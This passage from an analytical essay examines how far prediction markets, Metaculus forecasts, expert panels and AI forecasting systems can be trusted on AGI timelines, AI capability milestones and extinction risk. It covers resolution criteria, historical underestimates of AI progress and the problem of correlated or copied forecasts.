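A Manifold market once showed a 30% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, according to the same article on long-term markets, although the argument above predicts a price of zero. The stakes were only mana, so some people may have bet to express an opinion. Opportunity cost also discourages traders from correcting such a price. Someone who could make 10% a year on other Manifold questions would have no reason to bet against extinction on a six-year contract until the market's probability rose above 44%, even if she were certain that humanity would survive. The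 discount on post-disaster money pushes the price down while opportunity cost holds it up, and a reader can't tell from the price alone which effect is larger.

Metaculus replies that it asks forecasters for their true beliefs, and nobody has to imagine spending the winnings. Its 168 forecasters on the question put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on forecasters being honest. Nobody will be around to receive a score for correctly predicting extinction, so a forecaster who cared only about points would enter the lowest number the site allows. The 1% may well be sincere, but the scoring system wouldn't reward forecasters for entering a higher number even if they believed it.

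Long-term interest rates are another signal, and they come from far more liquid markets than prediction markets. People who expected either explosive growth or extinction would have less reason to save, so inflation-adjusted rates should rise in both cases. A rise therefore wouldn't show which outcome people expected, and because rates also depend on government borrowing and central-bank policy, they can't be used to infer a date for AGI.

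### What counts as AGI?

Readers who want to know when AGI will arrive usually have in mind something like AI that can do most office jobs or run its own research. Metaculus's two main questions on AGI instead each require one system to pass four tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), by the user Anthony, sets the easier standard.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
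|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test common sense through ambiguous pronouns | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, counting only one answer to each |
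| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions |

In a Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. "Adversarial" means that the judges ask hard questions designed to expose the machine. The system must also be "unified", so a developer can't bundle four specialist programs. On the harder question, for instance, the system should be able to explain its answers and report on its progress with the car.

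Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder question and its resolution rules. It can resolve through a direct demonstration of all four abilities, a credible statement by developers that their system has them, or a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system, even if the judgment comes later. The copy had 23 traders and an expected date in 2036, several years later than the Metaculus median. Part of that gap may exist because Manifold uses an average, which a few very late dates can make later.

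Both Metaculus questions were still open in late 2026. Their medians have moved a great deal:

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | | October 2031 |
| Late 2024 | 11 December 2026 | |
| Start of 2025 | | July 2031 |
| Early 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | | November 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
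| November 2026 | | 15 April 2030 |

The 25-year drop between 2022 and 2023, which The Decoder reported, followed rapid advances in language models. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the later swing to excitement over the first models trained to reason at length, then disappointment when their gains in mathematics and coding didn't carry over to tasks like booking a flight. Much of the improvement had also come from giving models more time to think, which was too expensive to keep increasing at the same rate.

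The most recent Metaculus median is within two weeks of the one from early 2025, but forecasters now expect general AI sooner than their old forecast implied. In early 2025 they gave a 25% chance that it would arrive before 10 October 2026. Once that date passed without it, forecasters who had learned nothing else should have moved their median later, to the old forecast's 62.5th percentile, which was somewhere between April 2030 and April 2038. The median is also a poor measure of how much forecasters disagree or how unsure they are. When it stood at 8 November 2030, the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

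These dates depend heavily on the details of the criteria. An AI company has little commercial reason to have its best model play *Montezuma's Revenge* under the right conditions or build a toy Ferrari, so forecasters have to guess whether anyone will run these tests. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader put 500 mana on No because of the Atari game and the "unified system" requirement. Another person refused to trade because the market relied on agreement among industry experts, whom this person considered biased.

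Tests can also go out of date before anyone passes them. The Loebner Prize no longer takes place, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as ambiguous in March 2025. The question on weakly general AI can still be resolved, because it requires only a test of the same type, but someone will have to decide which tests qualify.

Many people object that a system could pass all four tests without being general. A post summarised by Longterm Wiki warns that such a system might still be unable to act independently enough to replace human workers. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, and it stood at 76% for "too weak". With only seven traders, that price is weak evidence, but the objection is reasonable because none of the four tests requires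 a system to learn a job over several months or finish a long project without help. For some purposes the question is instead too hard, since the model car test could delay the date until long after AI had transformed every desk job.

The best defence of the criteria is that they at least give readers a precise proxy for AGI, which they can see and adjust for, when the alternative is often no definition at all. The 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report* ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), asks how anyone could mark this right or wrong a year later. Lee contrasts it with the definition used by LEAP, a forecasting panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). LEAP counts AI as AGI when it outperforms the top 10% of experts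 on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median was 2050, about twenty years later than Metaculus's. The definitions may not account for the whole gap, because the two groups contain different people, but anyone who quotes either date as "when AGI arrives" leaves out an important part of the forecast, its definition of AGI.

A question about AGI can also resolve on a company's claim to have built it. TechBullion reported a 40% price on a Kalshi contract about OpenAI and AGI. If a contract like that pays out when OpenAI announces AGI, its traders are forecasting the company's publicity and legal strategy along with its research. A company might announce AGI early to impress investors, or avoid the word for years because of how it would affect contracts and regulation. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of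 release, and the question resolved No. In late October 2025, its forecasters gave a 1% chance that any major lab would claim AGI that year. These questions are easy to settle and useful for predicting what companies will say. The question on general AI can also resolve on a developer's word, but the developer has to say that the system can pass the four tests, which outsiders could then check.

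## Which way forecasters err about AI

Even when a question defines AGI as the reader would, the odds can mislead if the people who set them tend to err in the same direction. Some critics say AI questions attract enthusiasts who expect AGI too soon, while others say forecasters keep underestimating how fast AI improves.

### Do enthusiasts set the odds?

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus or trade on Manifold, and people who think AGI is decades away may not bother. Suppose half of all informed people expect AGI in 2035 and half in 2060, but the first group is four times as likely to enter a forecast. Then 80% of the forecasts are for 2035, and the median is 2035 too. This could explain part of the twenty-year gap between Metaculus and LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes 339 experts chosen from industry, academia and policy. Choosing the participants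 should reduce the problem, although experts still have to agree to take part.

Volunteer forecasters can be a lopsided group. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its own newsletter, for a survey on AI progress in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

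Some well-known forecasts of AI progress have been too early. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five forecasts, and only one had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, and most of these came from people who run AI companies, not from the crowds on Metaculus or Manifold.

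In late 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of "weakly general" AI was 11 December 2026, which also looks too early. This is mild evidence that forecasters were too optimistic, because even well-calibrated median dates should be too early half the time, and this one also depended on a lab choosing to work on an old Atari game.

### The record of underestimates

The Forecasting Research Institute has better evidence for the opposite charge. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and in 2025 it scored the first 38 questions to resolve. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

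| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts did so by less. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four, so it is safer to treat the results as closer to a single surprise, which favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

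Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they weren't cautious about every technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, found more underestimates when he checked forecasts from the following years, including his own (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most of the LEAP panel had expected less. AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

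AI nearly reached one forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed. In April and May, LEAP asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

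Todd thinks AI company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly. Developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. His assessment is a useful correction to the Ledger's one-in-five figure, because a forecast can miss its deadline and still be closer to the truth than a forecast of slow progress.

The AI Digest volunteers are a good test of the first charge, since they were about as enthusiastic as forecasters get. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly either close or too low:

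| Question about 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
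| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did overestimate public concern, which fits a pattern of expecting more social and political change than occurs. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) revisited Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of 2026. Kokotajlo was right about chatbots, AI agents and the size of training runs. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifted people's political views, and an internet split into ideological camps, but these mostly didn't happen. In *AI 2027*, a later scenario he wrote with a team, China centralises its AI labs by mid-2026, but the actual labs still compete with one another.

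The direction of the error seems to depend on the question. Forecasts of what AI can do, and of what customers will pay for it, have mostly been too low. Forecasts of how the public and governments will respond have more often been too high, though the evidence for that is a handful of cases. Adjusting every AI forecast upward would therefore make forecasts of public and government responses less accurate.

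### The Millennium Problem forecast

Scott Alexander makes the strongest claim that forecasters underestimate AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), he wrote in November that top human and AI forecasters had done so every year. As an example, he said that in the summer they had given AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026. The Millennium Problems are famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each, and six were still open.

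On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had solved one of the six open Millennium Prize Problems. The system proved that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, and OpenAI released a version of the proof that a computer can check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a second, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude.

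A rival forecaster who had said 40% would have given the event eight times the probability that the 5% forecasters did. An observer who had trusted the two equally should now put 89% of their trust in the rival. One who had trusted the 5% forecasters at nine to one should still favour them, but only by nine to eight. The second proof doesn't count as another failed forecast, because the first had already settled the question, but it makes the September result harder to dismiss as a fluke.

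Like the SB 1047 veto, this one event can't show that the forecasters are miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated person who makes twenty unrelated forecasts of 5% has a 64% chance of seeing at least one come true. Alexander also chose his example after the event, and people rarely write about the low forecasts that were right. For instance, the Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa asked in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* whether an AI would do so before July 2025. The 73 forecasters gave this a 1% chance, and it didn't happen.

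Some of the low odds also reflected rules about publication and waiting periods. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026 its median was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters, and OpenAI's announcement alone would not have resolved the question. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2027. Many of the forecasters who gave low odds pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

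Paperwork can't explain all of the forecasters' error, though. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by December 2027, and he attributes that estimate to his doubts that AI would have genuinely new insights.

Alexander reports that some experts don't think AI forecasting has a special problem. They have a reasonable case, because forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress speeds up next year. If it does, each of ten milestones has a 50% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, none of them will happen. A perfect forecaster gives each milestone a 10% chance. In four years out of five, no milestones happen, and in the fifth, about five happen at once and the forecaster looks badly wrong.

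Longer track records also give the sceptics some support. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an earlier article by Alexander in Asterisk, compared a 2016 survey of AI researchers with what had happened since and concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right."

But the defence gets weaker every time forecasters are surprised in the same direction. After one fast year, they should consider another more likely. Todd says his forecasts from early 2025 were often halfway between the old trend and a faster one that had begun in 2024, and that he had corrected this by the end of the year. If other forecasters have made the same correction, readers who still adjust for the old bias will overshoot.

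### From benchmarks to AGI dates

The 2022 tournament's organisers found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so the results give little support for adopting the AGI date of those with the best record on short-term questions.

The AI Digest survey had a similar result. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later timelines did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

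Two people can agree about next year's AI test scores and disagree about what those scores mean for when AGI will arrive. Suppose both expect AI to score 90% on a coding test. The first thinks a system that good can soon run a research project by itself. The second thinks real projects need years of judgment that no test measures, and expects AGI twenty years later than the first does. If AI then scores 90%, both forecasts of the score are correct, but the result doesn't show who is right about AGI.

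Forecasters can do well on the short-term questions mostly by extending a trend. A date for AGI also depends on whether the trend lasts, whether companies can keep paying for it, and whether governments step in. Nardo's point that politics is much harder to extrapolate matters more as the horizon gets longer. Because capability is part of an AGI forecast, the record of underestimates is some reason to think that AGI dates are too late, but we can't tell from it by how many years.

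Superforecasters are no longer more sceptical than domain experts about how soon AGI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while domain experts gave 9%. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AGI in 2047, slightly earlier than the median expert.

### Can extinction odds guide policy?

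Short-term accuracy is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict when AGI will arrive, and even weaker evidence that they can estimate the risk of extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids with a physical model, but nobody has such a model for AI. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster's judgment about extinction is reliable.

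The arithmetic of rare events supports them. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated disasters whose true chance is one in 10,000. There is a 99% chance that none happens, but there would be a 37% chance of that even if the 1% forecasts were correct. So if none happens, the evidence favors the true chance over the forecast by less than 3 to 1, even though the forecast was 100 times too high.

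One reply is that governments can't avoid relying on an estimate, because a government that refuses to regulate on the grounds that the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the risk is small. Another is that a rough number can be good enough for some decisions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at about 1%, and experts put it at about 6%. Both groups can agree on a cheap precaution that is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%. They would disagree about an expensive one that is worthwhile only above 3%, and no track record can settle which group is right.

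Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which would include a precaution that imposes little burden. Their argument is a good reason not to justify a burdensome law with a single Metaculus forecast, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

### When odds copy other odds

Several sources that give the same number are stronger evidence if they reached it independently. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and then sees a market at 80%. If a writer also reaches 80% from entirely separate evidence, the reader should go up to about 94%, because each source supports Yes by 4 to 1 and together they support it by 16 to 1. If the writer got the 80% from the market, the reader should stay at 80%.

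Forecasts about AI are prone to this kind of double counting. A Metaculus forecaster can see the community prediction and enter something close to it. A newsletter may then quote the result, and Manifold traders may read the newsletter and trade on it. If Manifold's odds rise, Metaculus forecasters can mistake the rise for independent confirmation, even if it began with one person's hunch on Metaculus.

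Mowshowitz's remedy, as with the *State of AI Report* predictions, was to write down his own probability before looking at the market price. His first estimate then contained information the market might lack, though it wasn't completely independent of the market, because he reads the same news as the traders and some of them read his work.

In an earlier round of predictions, he had 30 wins and 12 losses against Manifold. That count means little without the prices he paid. A record that good would occur less than 1% of the time if every bet were a coin toss, but someone who bought only favourites at 71 cents would also expect to win about 30 of 42 bets, and would only break even. His profit would be a better measure of whether he knew more than the market.

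AI forecasters can copy market prices too. ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and AI forecasters, gives the AI forecasters the current market price on some of its questions. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test had scored worse than the price they were given. None had reliably beaten it, after adjusting for the number of forecasters tested. If a market gives 30% and an AI forecaster gives 31%, the forecaster may have copied the market, so a writer who quotes both may be quoting only one independent opinion.

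### What AI forecasters add

Alexander wrote that by November 2026, AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Good Judgment, a company that sells the work of superforecasters, had disputed an earlier claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objected that ForecastBench was comparing new AI systems with human forecasts collected in 2024. That objection to ForecastBench is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, but AI systems took the top two places.

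AI forecasting systems are cheap enough to use on questions that nobody would pay a team of superforecasters to study. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one built by FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance, with 212 sources. A competitor, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. When only a handful of Manifold traders are betting on an obscure state bill, a forecast like this could easily be more accurate than the market price.

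AI forecasters can also answer conditional questions without tying up anyone's money, though they may not answer them well yet. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts he spoke to thought it was still behind the best humans. The institute is now testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real bill like SB 1047.

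Alexander himself hesitated to trust the forecasts when they became uncomfortable. He asked about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. His movement was spending heavily to bring about such a treaty, but FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He decided that such systems were probably unreliable on this question, and admitted that this was "a bad look". His reason was sound, since nobody has tested them on many questions like that, but it would apply equally to a forecast of 60%.

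He also expects that hundreds of AI agents could one day bet on each question and push the error down to the theoretical minimum. That depends on how different the agents are. If *n* forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, then averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*.

With a hundred independent forecasters, *ρ* is zero and the typical error shrinks by 90%. If *ρ* is 0.8, it shrinks by only about 10%. The hundred are then no more accurate than 1.25 independent forecasters would be, and adding a million more would hardly help.

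The 0.8 is only an illustration, but copies of one model share their training data and habits of reasoning, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. They also search the same web, where they can find the same Metaculus median. Extra copies help remove careless mistakes that vary between runs, such as a missed news story, but not a belief that all the copies share, such as an assumption that AI progress is about to slow down. Top human forecasters and AI systems both gave the 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem, so anyone who used the AI systems to check the humans would have become more confident in the same mistake.
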